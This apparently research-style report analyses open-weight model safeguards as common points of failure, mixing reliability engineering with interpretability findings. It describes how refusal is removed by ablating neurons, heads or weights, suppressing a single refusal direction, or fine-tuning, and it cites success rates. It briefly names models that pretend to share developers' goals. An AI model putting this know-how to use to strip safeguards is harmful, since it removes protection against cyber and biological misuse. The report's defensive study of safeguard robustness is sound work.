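# Concentrated safeguards in open-weight models as common points of failure

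## Open-weight models and the safeguards trained into them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a modern language model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a request. Before releasing such a model, a developer will usually train it to refuse harmful requests, like those for help with a cyberattack. This trained refusal is a safeguard, which is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. It is stored in the same files as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has the files can edit them.

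Researchers have traced refusal in several chat models to a small part of the network. Engineers call such a part a single point of failure if losing it is enough to disable the whole safeguard. Adding backups does not always help, because one shared cause can disable several of them at once, in what engineers call a common-cause failure.

### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

Many of the best-known chatbots run on closed-weight models, whose weights stay on servers the developer controls. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface, which lets the developer surround the model with checks. An input filter screens each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter screens the answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also watch for accounts that show signs of misuse and close them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight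 AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), developers of the most capable closed models often combine safety training of the model itself with classifiers and enforced usage policies.

Filters are separate programs, though, and the weights work without them, so people who run a model on their own machines can choose whether to use one. Casper and colleagues still think filters can be very valuable when released alongside an open model, but they note that anyone with access to the model can easily switch them off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the French developer Mistral released such a filter in 2026, a small classifier called Shieldstral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A business can use Shieldstral to screen its chatbot, but it doesn't constrain users who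 run a model themselves and choose to leave it out.

The protections that the Chinese developer Z.ai described when it launched its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in 2026 are split in the same way. The reporters Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai can run the screening and monitoring on its own service, but a downloaded copy of the model includes only the effects of the training.

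A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work.

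None of this makes open release a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can host an open model privately, adapt it to a task, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or withdraw. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. For example, researchers outside the company that built a model need them to look for the parts of the model responsible for refusal.

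### How developers train refusal

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. At this stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. A question about explosives may get an answer or a continuation in the style of a chemistry forum, depending on which is likelier given the training text. Developers train the model to refuse later, usually in two steps.

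In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Training then adjusts the weights to make each token of the reply more probable, given the request and the tokens before it. Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on new data. The examples have to include plenty of harmless requests with helpful answers. Otherwise the model drifts towards over-refusal, refusing requests it should help with, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

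The next step is preference optimisation, in which a person, or another model following written instructions, picks the better of two answers to the same request. For a harmful request, the better answer is normally the refusal. One method trains a separate reward model to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

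A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, does without the reward model. For each answer, let Δ be the log-probability that the model now gives it, minus the log-probability that a frozen copy from before this step gives it. Training minimises

−log σ( β · [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)] )

where β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

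All of these methods score only what the model writes. Two sets of weights that produce the same text with the same probabilities get the same score, even if one would withstand damage better. The formulas therefore do not reward a refusal for depending on many parts of the network rather than a few.

Refusal training doesn't remove a model's knowledge, so the capability remains if the refusal is removed. Developers can separately try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material by leaving it out of the training data from the start. Casper and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that filtering out whole scientific or engineering domains can build more durable safeguards, though one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss did not work. It also remains unclear how to handle subjects like hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

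The usual measure of how well refusal holds is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. If a model gives harmful answers to 3 of 100 test prompts, and to 80 of them after someone alters it, its rate has risen from 3% to 80%. The rate depends on which prompts are used and on who or what judges the answers. A damaged model may stop refusing and produce nonsense, which a crude judge that only checks for phrases like "I can't help" will count as a successful attack. A low rate can also mislead, since a model that refuses everything scores 0%. Careful studies therefore also measure over-refusal and general ability.

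### Open models and their safeguards in 2026

How much this matters depends on what open models can do, and by late 2026 they were close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built to track progress over time. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison covers only closed models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores sooner in private.

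In mid-2026, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between open and closed models on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months before. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Safeguards barely interfered with the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison, occasionally refused, mostly on tasks that involved reverse-engineering software.

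The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive-hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

A July assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) is somewhat more favourable to GLM-5.2. It found that the model would help develop software exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which suggests that it blocked some. The model also seemed harder to jailbreak (to talk out of its refusals with clever prompts) than other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. But CAISI warned that people who host the model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well those safeguards stand up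 to prompts. The same warning applies to every open model.

Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has layered protection, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that the company had released the model without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published their paper, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*.

Models that refused until somebody changed them are better evidence of how refusal breaks than models that hardly refused to begin with. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), published in Transformer. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 models under one such tag in May, up from about 600 in 2024.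 These counts of listings show that removing refusal has become routine, but not how many different original models are involved or how many people use the altered ones. An altered model also need not serve a harmful purpose.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few of the parts come up again and again in research on refusal.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward network. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

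Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head calculates how relevant each earlier token is, takes a weighted mix of information from those tokens, and adds the result to the current token's vector. If a request mentions a bomb and two sentences later says "explain how to make one of these at home", attention can carry information about the bomb to the vector at "these". Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each layer and 1,024 in total.

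The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of intermediate numbers and then compresses that list back to the original size. A neuron is one coordinate of the intermediate list. In a simplified form, neuron i calculates

aᵢ = f(wᵢ · h)

where h is the incoming vector, wᵢ is a set of weights belonging to that neuron, the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and f is a simple non-linear function. The neuron then contributes aᵢ times a second vector of its own, vᵢ, to the output. So each neuron responds to some pattern in its input and, when it finds the pattern, pushes the output a certain way. Many recent models, Llama 2 among them, multiply two readings of h together instead of taking one, but the idea is the same. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, or about 352,000 in all, and one per cent of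 them would be some 3,500.

Heads and neurons don't overwrite the vector they receive. They add to it. Researchers call the vector at each position, as it passes up through the layers, the residual stream, and it is a running sum:

h(final) = h(start) + everything the attention heads added + everything the feed-forward networks added

Each later part takes the rescaled running total as its input, and the model predicts the next token from the final total.

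A direction is a line in the space of these vectors along which some property varies. To read a direction, one takes a unit vector r along it and computes the number r · h. If r represents the tendency to refuse, this number should be high for a harmful request and low for a request for a soup recipe. Because the stream is a sum, r · h is also a sum, and one can calculate how much each head and neuron contributed to it.

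Refusal can be concentrated in more than one way. It might depend on a small set of neurons. Alternatively, thousands of neurons and attention heads might each add a little to the same direction in the model's activations, and everything later in the network might depend on that direction. The second arrangement looks redundant if one counts components, since no single one matters much, but the shared direction is still a single point of failure.

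### Three kinds of tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations (the numbers it computes while running) in a way that weakens its safeguards, intentionally or not. The main kinds of tampering differ in what they change.

Removing components means switching off particular neurons, attention heads or weights and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Researchers call this ablation when they do it to find out what depends on a part. Pruning makes the change permanent. It can damage a safeguard by accident, even when developers prune a model only to make it cheaper to run. The effect on refusal depends on whether the remaining parts can do what the removed ones did.

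Suppressing a direction leaves every component in place but stops the residual stream from varying along one line, so later layers no longer receive what the heads and neurons add along that line. Spare neurons don't protect against this if they all write to the suppressed direction, but a second direction that could trigger refusal independently might.

Fine-tuning can change many weights at once, each perhaps by very little. The person doing it doesn't need to know which weights produce refusal, because training makes whichever changes fit the new data. Fine-tuning requires data and computing power, and it can also do harm by accident. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to bring out harmful behaviour. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. On that view, no training method will make refusal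 permanent, and a defender can only hope to make removing it require a lot of data and computing power.

How hard it is to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model depends partly on how refusal is implemented inside the network. All copies of a released model start out identical, so a change that works on one will work on all of them. If refusal depends on a few parts of the network, a single change might disable it in every copy, for requests about malware and pathogens alike. Developers might be able to train the model differently, so that it still refuses after losing those parts.

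## How engineers analyse failures that share a cause

A model that could lose some of its parts and still refuse would have redundancy, meaning more than one component able to do the same job. Designers of nuclear plants and aircraft have relied on redundancy for decades and have learned, sometimes from accidents, that a backup can fail at the same time as the part it backs up. Their methods for predicting such failures only partly apply to language models, because a person who tampers with a model behaves differently from a pump that wears out.

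### Series, parallel and voting systems

Suppose each component in a system fails with probability Q when the system needs it, and failures are independent, so one component's failure doesn't change the probability of another's. In a series system every component has to work, so the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ⁿ, where n is the number of components. In a parallel system one working component is enough, so the system fails only if all n components fail, which has probability Qⁿ. If Q is 0.01, a two-component system fails about 2% of the time in series and 0.01% of the time in parallel.

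A k-out-of-n system works as long as at least k of its n components do. Three flight computers that act on the majority's answer are a 2-out-of-3 system, which fails with probability

3Q²(1 − Q) + Q³

or about 0.0003 if Q is 0.01. That is worse than the 0.0001 for a parallel pair, but when two computers disagree, nothing tells the aircraft which one is wrong. Voting also helps only if the components are fairly reliable to begin with. If Q is 0.6, the three computers together fail 65% of the time, more often than one alone.

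### Fault trees and cut sets

Real systems mix these arrangements, and engineers use fault trees to keep track of them. A fault tree starts from the outcome the analyst wants to avoid and works down to the component failures that could produce it. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event directly below the gate happens, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does.

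Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, A and B, that share one power supply, and either pump alone can cool it. Cooling stops if the power supply fails or if both pumps fail. A cut set is a set of components whose joint failure makes the system fail. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is also a cut set. This reactor has two minimal cut sets, {power supply} and {pump A, pump B}. The power supply and pump A together also form a cut set, but it is not minimal because losing the power supply alone stops cooling.

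When failures are rare and independent, engineers can approximate the chance that the system fails by multiplying the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding the results. If each pump fails with probability 0.01 and the power supply with probability 0.001, the total is (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011. Most of the risk comes from the power supply, even though it is one-tenth as likely to fail as either pump, because it is a single point of failure, a cut set with one member.

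Suppose each pump now has its own power supply, so the drawing no longer contains a single point of failure. Both pumps can still seize if a technician tops them up with the wrong oil. This is a common-cause failure. The analyst adds "wrong oil in both pumps" to the fault tree as a cause of failure for both pump A and pump B. The event forms a cut set by itself, so the arithmetic is the same as for a single point of failure. But it is harder to find than a shared power supply, because it isn't on the drawing and the analyst has to think of it.

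Analysts separate the root cause of such a failure from the coupling factor that spreads it. Here the root cause was the oil, and the coupling factor was that one technician serviced both pumps on the same day. Other common coupling factors are a shared design, hardware, installation crew or environment. The plant could address the root cause by labelling its oil drums better, or the coupling factor by having different people service the pumps in different weeks. The second remedy also protects against mistakes that nobody has foreseen.

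### Why adding copies stops helping

Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, introduced a simple way to quantify such failures, now known as the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failure probability, Q, by cause. A share β comes from causes that disable all the components together, so the probability of a shared failure is βQ. The rest, (1 − β)Q, comes from causes that affect one component at a time.

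A parallel system of n components can fail in two ways. Either all the components fail separately, with probability ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ, or the shared cause strikes. Adding the two gives

P(system fails) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ

The sum counts the tiny chance of both happening twice, which makes almost no difference when Q is small.

If Q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, a tenth of failures come from the shared cause. For two components, the first term is then 0.009² = 0.000081 and the second is 0.001, for a total of about 0.00108.

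| Components in parallel | Failure probability if independent | Failure probability if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010007 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.001000007 |

Adding a second component cuts the risk by a factor of nine, but adding a third and fourth barely reduces it further. The risk never drops below βQ, which is 0.001 here, however many components the designer adds. An analyst who assumed the components fail independently would underestimate the risk for four components by a factor of a hundred thousand.

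Weakening the shared cause reduces the risk more than adding components does. If the designer keeps two components and halves β to 0.05, the risk falls to about 0.0006, well below the risk with four components at the old β. Even a rare shared cause can matter. For a pair of components, it adds more to the risk than independent failures do once β exceeds about Q. If each component fails one time in a hundred, that threshold is reached when about 1% of failures are shared.

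Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, reported that the redundant channels that shut down a reactor were orders of magnitude more likely to all fail from a shared cause than by chance. Fleming later helped to write a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1988). The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every component in a group, which can be too pessimistic for large groups. Risk assessments of American nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed models, with separate parameters for causes that disable two components, three components and so on.

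### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers usually reduce β through diversity, which means using redundant components that work in different ways. A plant might have one pump driven by electricity and another by steam, so that a power cut stops only the electric one.

Redundant copies of a program need diversity even more than redundant pumps do, because every copy has the same bugs. In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists promoted N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The promised gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Some proponents thought this method would reduce the testing each version needed, and someone even suggested that mail-order software from hobbyists would be good enough.

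John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, doubted that separate programmers would make unrelated mistakes. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this directly. They had 27 students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The problem came from an aerospace company, and the specification had already been corrected once in an earlier experiment. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same bugs from every program.

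Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 127 such inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic for independence was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence.

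Similar training at one university doesn't explain the result, because every common fault involved programs from both universities. Some faults came from the same gap in understanding. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they make is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

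The strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the best-known advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They blamed what Avizienis called a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and said that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They argued that a disciplined method would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiment, in which six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance and only two of those faults were identical.

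In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a voting system fails when several programs are wrong on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. They had found no sign in the published papers that the UCLA experiment had tested for independence. Their own programs, with an average failure rate of 0.0007, were also more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities also rejected independence, and its results were the hardest for the critics to dismiss because it used a method close to UCLA's and had one of the critics on its team. Nobody had compared methods of writing programs on the same problem, so it was still unknown whether a stricter method would reduce shared failures.

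Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data. Groups of three programs failed at a rate of 0.00004, about one-eighteenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical systems require, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

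Redundant systems can work without voting. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two different programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. A safeguard is fail-closed in the same way if it still refuses after part of it has failed.

### Problems that are hard for everyone

A model by the researchers Eckhardt and Lee explains how people who never speak to each other can produce programs that fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write software and then check it. Let b(x) be the probability that the first system fails on a case x, and t(x) the probability that the second does. Even if the two are independent on any given case, the probability that both fail, averaged over all cases, is

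P(both fail) = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E stands for the average over cases and Cov for the covariance, which is positive when the cases that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other.

For example, suppose that 1% of cases are hard, that each system fails on half of these, and that neither fails on anything else. Each then fails on 0.5% of all cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.000025, but the true chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, a hundred times higher. The covariance can also be negative, if one system is strong where the other is weak, and both then fail less often than independence would predict. This is the best argument for deliberately choosing different methods, because asking two people to work separately does nothing to make the covariance negative.

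Recent experiments with AI programmers have found the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which wrote 48 programs using a mix of models and programming languages. Many of the programs' failures on a million random inputs coincided, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ghanem describes a second experiment, with twelve models and 224 problems, in which voting among five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

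Ghanem argues that AI systems share more than the difficulty of the task. They may have learned from the same public text, started from the same base model, or gone through the same safety training. Two separate companies can therefore sell products with the same blind spots. For open-weight models, a filter built from the same base model as the chatbot it guards may miss the requests that the chatbot wrongly answers. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet measured the effect across all the roles he discusses (building, defending and testing software).

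### Alignment techniques with failures in common

Developers often describe their safety measures as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that should not all fail at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how independent the layers are. In their opening example, which is much like the table above, a single technique with a 1% chance of failure leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

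Dung and Mai then judged whether each of seven techniques would be vulnerable to each of seven conditions that might defeat it, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Three techniques that fit easily into current practice shared nearly all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai attributed this overlap to the fact that all three are variations on one training process, which is a coupling factor in the terms used above.

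They found debate and representation engineering to be a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering reads and changes directions in a model's activations. They judged that only alignment training that carries over badly to new situations would clearly make both fail. Nobody has yet shown that the two would work together in a leading model.

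A less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a more reliable one if its failures are unrelated to those of the existing safeguard. If the existing safeguard fails on 10% of cases, adding a second that fails on only 5%, but always on cases where the first also fails, reduces the joint failure rate to 5%. Adding one that fails on 20% of cases, independently of the first, reduces it to 2%.

The grid is much less certain than this arithmetic. It records the judgement of two researchers, Dung and Mai, who call their analysis exploratory, and it isn't always consistent. The grid lists iterated amplification, a method in which humans break tasks into pieces for AI systems, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the accompanying text says it may be prone to both. The grid also wasn't designed to cover tampering. Its closest entry is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model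 on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly more generally. Dung and Mai judged all three of the easily adopted techniques vulnerable to it.

### When someone chooses what to break

All of these calculations start from failure rates, which describe accidental failures. Q makes sense for a pump because pumps wear out at unpredictable times, but a tamperer chooses which component to attack. If refusal depends on one component that almost never fails by accident, that reliability doesn't help against a tamperer, who will target that component directly.

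Two hypothetical safeguards show how resistance to chance failure can differ from resistance to tampering. The first has a single component that fails by chance once in a million uses. The second has three components, any of which is enough on its own, and each fails independently 5% of the time, so all three fail together about once in 8,000 uses. By the usual measure, the rate of chance failure, the first safeguard is 125 times as good. But a tamperer can defeat it with one change, while defeating the second takes three.

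The useful figures for assessing a system against a tamperer are therefore the size of the smallest cut set and the effort needed to find and disable it. If disabling the members of the easiest cut set one by one takes a total effort of C, and using a shared cause to disable everything takes an effort of S, the tamperer needs only the smaller of the two. Adding components raises C but not S. Once C is higher than S, further components don't increase the effort the tamperer needs, just as further pumps didn't change the risk once the wrong oil accounted for most of it.

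Diversity also helps against tampering if each extra mechanism forces the tamperer to do a separate piece of work. It helps less than it does against chance failures, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply, while the work of removing safeguards usually only adds up. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together one time in a million, but three that each take an hour to remove take about three hours in total.

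The tamperer needs the model to stay useful, a constraint that a saboteur in a power plant might not have. A model that has stopped refusing is of little use if it can no longer write a working program or a coherent paragraph. The cut sets that matter are therefore the ones whose loss leaves the model's other abilities more or less intact, and any assessment of a cut set has to include the damage to those abilities.

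Accidental tampering falls between random failure and deliberate attack. A developer who prunes a model to make it cheaper to run isn't looking for the parts responsible for refusal, and may or may not damage them. Average failure rates are more informative here than for deliberate attacks, although pruning methods don't select neurons at random.

### Neurons as components

In a language model, the natural components are neurons and attention heads. A neuron adds a larger or smaller amount to the residual stream, the running total that later layers take as input, rather than simply working or failing like a pump. Refusal therefore behaves more like a weighted vote.

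In a toy example, a model refuses whenever the contributions towards refusal add up to at least 6, and 1,000 neurons supply a total of 10. If each neuron contributes 0.01, someone tampering with the model has to remove 401 of them to bring the total below 6. In a second model, ten of the neurons contribute 0.8 each and the other 990 share the remaining 2. This model refuses the same requests as the first before any tampering, but removing six of those ten neurons is enough to bring its total below 6.

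Spreading the contributions out increases the smallest cut set from 6 neurons to 401. It doesn't address shared causes of failure, of which a language model has at least three possible ones.

A shared direction is the most obvious coupling factor. If somebody suppresses it, the suppression is the root cause, and all 1,000 neurons fail together because they express refusal in the same way.

Shared training data can cause a joint failure without any tampering. If all the refusal examples are polite questions in English, every component that learned from them may misclassify a request in another language or an unusual format. Such requests are like the cases in Eckhardt and Lee's model that are hard for everyone. Two refusal mechanisms trained on the same examples could both fail on them, even if they use different neurons and directions.

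Fine-tuning is the broadest of the three. The root cause is the new data, and the coupling factor is the training process, which can change any component that affects the model's answers.

Nuclear analysts estimate β from decades of operating records, but no comparable record exists for tampering with models. Researchers instead have to intervene in a particular model, by switching off neurons or suppressing a direction, and measure how much they must change before the model stops refusing.

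## Which parts of a model carry refusal

Researchers have reported finding refusal in single weights, neurons, attention heads, whole layers and directions. Their results are hard to compare, partly because "this part carries refusal" can mean three things.

The claim that a part of a model carries refusal can have three meanings. The part's activity may correlate with refusal, whether or not it causes the model to refuse. Switching the part on may restore refusal in a model that lacks it, even if an intact model can refuse without it. Or refusal may depend on the part, so that removing that part alone stops the model from refusing. Only a part that carries refusal in this third sense can be a single point of failure.

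Removing a model's components one at a time can miss those that carry refusal. If either of two components can produce refusal alone, removing just one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. The two still form a cut set, because removing both stops the refusal. Researchers have to remove components in groups to tell redundant ones from useless ones.

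How well an attention head distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones is a poor guide to whether refusal depends on it. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. More than half of the classifiers were over 95% accurate. But removing the heads that predicted best weakened refusal less than removing weights chosen by another method, for the same damage to the model's other abilities. Information about whether a request is harmful seems to be present in far more of the network than refusal depends on.

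*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. One feature, linked to words like "sorry", was active on 97% of refusals, but amplifying it never made the model open with an apology. A different feature controlled how the refusal began. The study compared refusals with wrong answers and did not look at harmful requests, but researchers studying those could also mistake a feature that accompanies refusal for one that controls it.

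### Weights and ranks

Wei and colleagues also ran one of the first large tests of which weights a model needs in order to refuse, using the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They looked for weights that mattered when the model refused but not when it followed ordinary instructions. (Their paper calls single weights "neurons", a word this report uses differently.) Removing these weights, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. The model's average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before.

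Wei and colleagues got a similar result with ranks. A weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes to one other. The rank of a matrix is the number of pieces it needs, but Wei and colleagues call the pieces themselves "ranks". Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix, or about 2.5%, was enough to break refusal. In one case the attack success rate rose to 71% while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

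Three per cent of a seven-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights, so this is a sparse cut set rather than a single component. A program can delete 200 million weights as easily as one, so the number may matter less to a tamperer than whether they can separate those weights from the ones the model uses for everything else. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for refusal, without sparing those with other uses, accuracy across six tests fell to about 0.35. Random guessing would score roughly 0.38, because three of the tests offer two options and three offer four.

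The main result also looks less clear-cut against that baseline, because a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 removes more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The study only checked answers for typical refusal phrases, so its attack success rate may count nonsensical answers as successes.

### Neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that could restore safety, rather than neurons that safety depends on. They took three models with about seven billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) and made two versions of each, one trained only to follow instructions and one that then also went through safety training with direct preference optimisation. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the two versions. As the version without safety training wrote answers, they replaced the activations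 of its top-ranked neurons at every token with those from the safety-trained version.

The transplant needed only about 20,000 neurons to recover over 90% of the safety performance, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The same number of random neurons, spread across the layers in the same way, had no effect. Safety was measured with a scoring model, where lower scores mean safer answers. On one set of prompts, the transplant lowered Llama 2's score from −2.4 to −12.0, compared with −11.8 for the safety-trained version. On a collection of jailbreak prompts, the score fell from 4.0 to −7.6, short of the safety-trained version's −10.5.

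Removing the same 20,000 neurons would not necessarily remove 90% of the safety. If either of two groups of neurons could produce refusal alone, copying one group's activations would restore refusal, but removing that group would leave the other to produce it. Chen and colleagues also used a training method that only rescales neurons' activations, and they don't know how far the result carries over to models whose safety training changed every weight.

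Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) reported in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that interfering with a single neuron can stop refusal, in seven models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

### Attention heads and layers

The evidence that refusal depends on a few attention heads is mixed. According to *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), removing selected heads made Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5 much less safe but barely affected their helpfulness. Some of the same heads mattered in both models, as might be expected since both started from the same Llama 2 weights. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also traces safety to a small subset of heads. But in *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), which tested versions of Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma, removing up to 20 heads that looked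 critical to safety reversed at most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals. Newer models may spread refusal over more heads, or the heads removed in that test may have only correlated with refusal.

Some attention heads make refusal less likely. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies such heads in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and explores switching them off to make the models safer.

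Earlier work using the SafeLayer method attributed safety to a run of consecutive layers near the middle of the network. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this result in four models but could not identify the layers in any of them (*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*).

### One refusal direction

The best-known result concerns a direction in a model's activations rather than a component. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that seemed to control refusal.

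The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions before any change, and mostly stopped refusing when the direction was suppressed. When the direction was added, they refused harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Refusal therefore depended on the direction, and adding the direction could produce it. This makes the direction a coupling factor for the neurons and heads that write to it.

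Suppressing the direction did little other damage. On standard tests, most of the altered models scored within the margin of error of the originals. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it.

Unlike the other models, the altered Llama 2 models gave far fewer harmful answers when they ran with their default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The 7B model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without the prompt and 22.6% with it. For the 70B model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen models showed no such gap. Llama 2 could evidently still refuse without the direction if its instructions called for it, but this is a weak backup against tampering because anyone running the model can leave out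 the system prompt.

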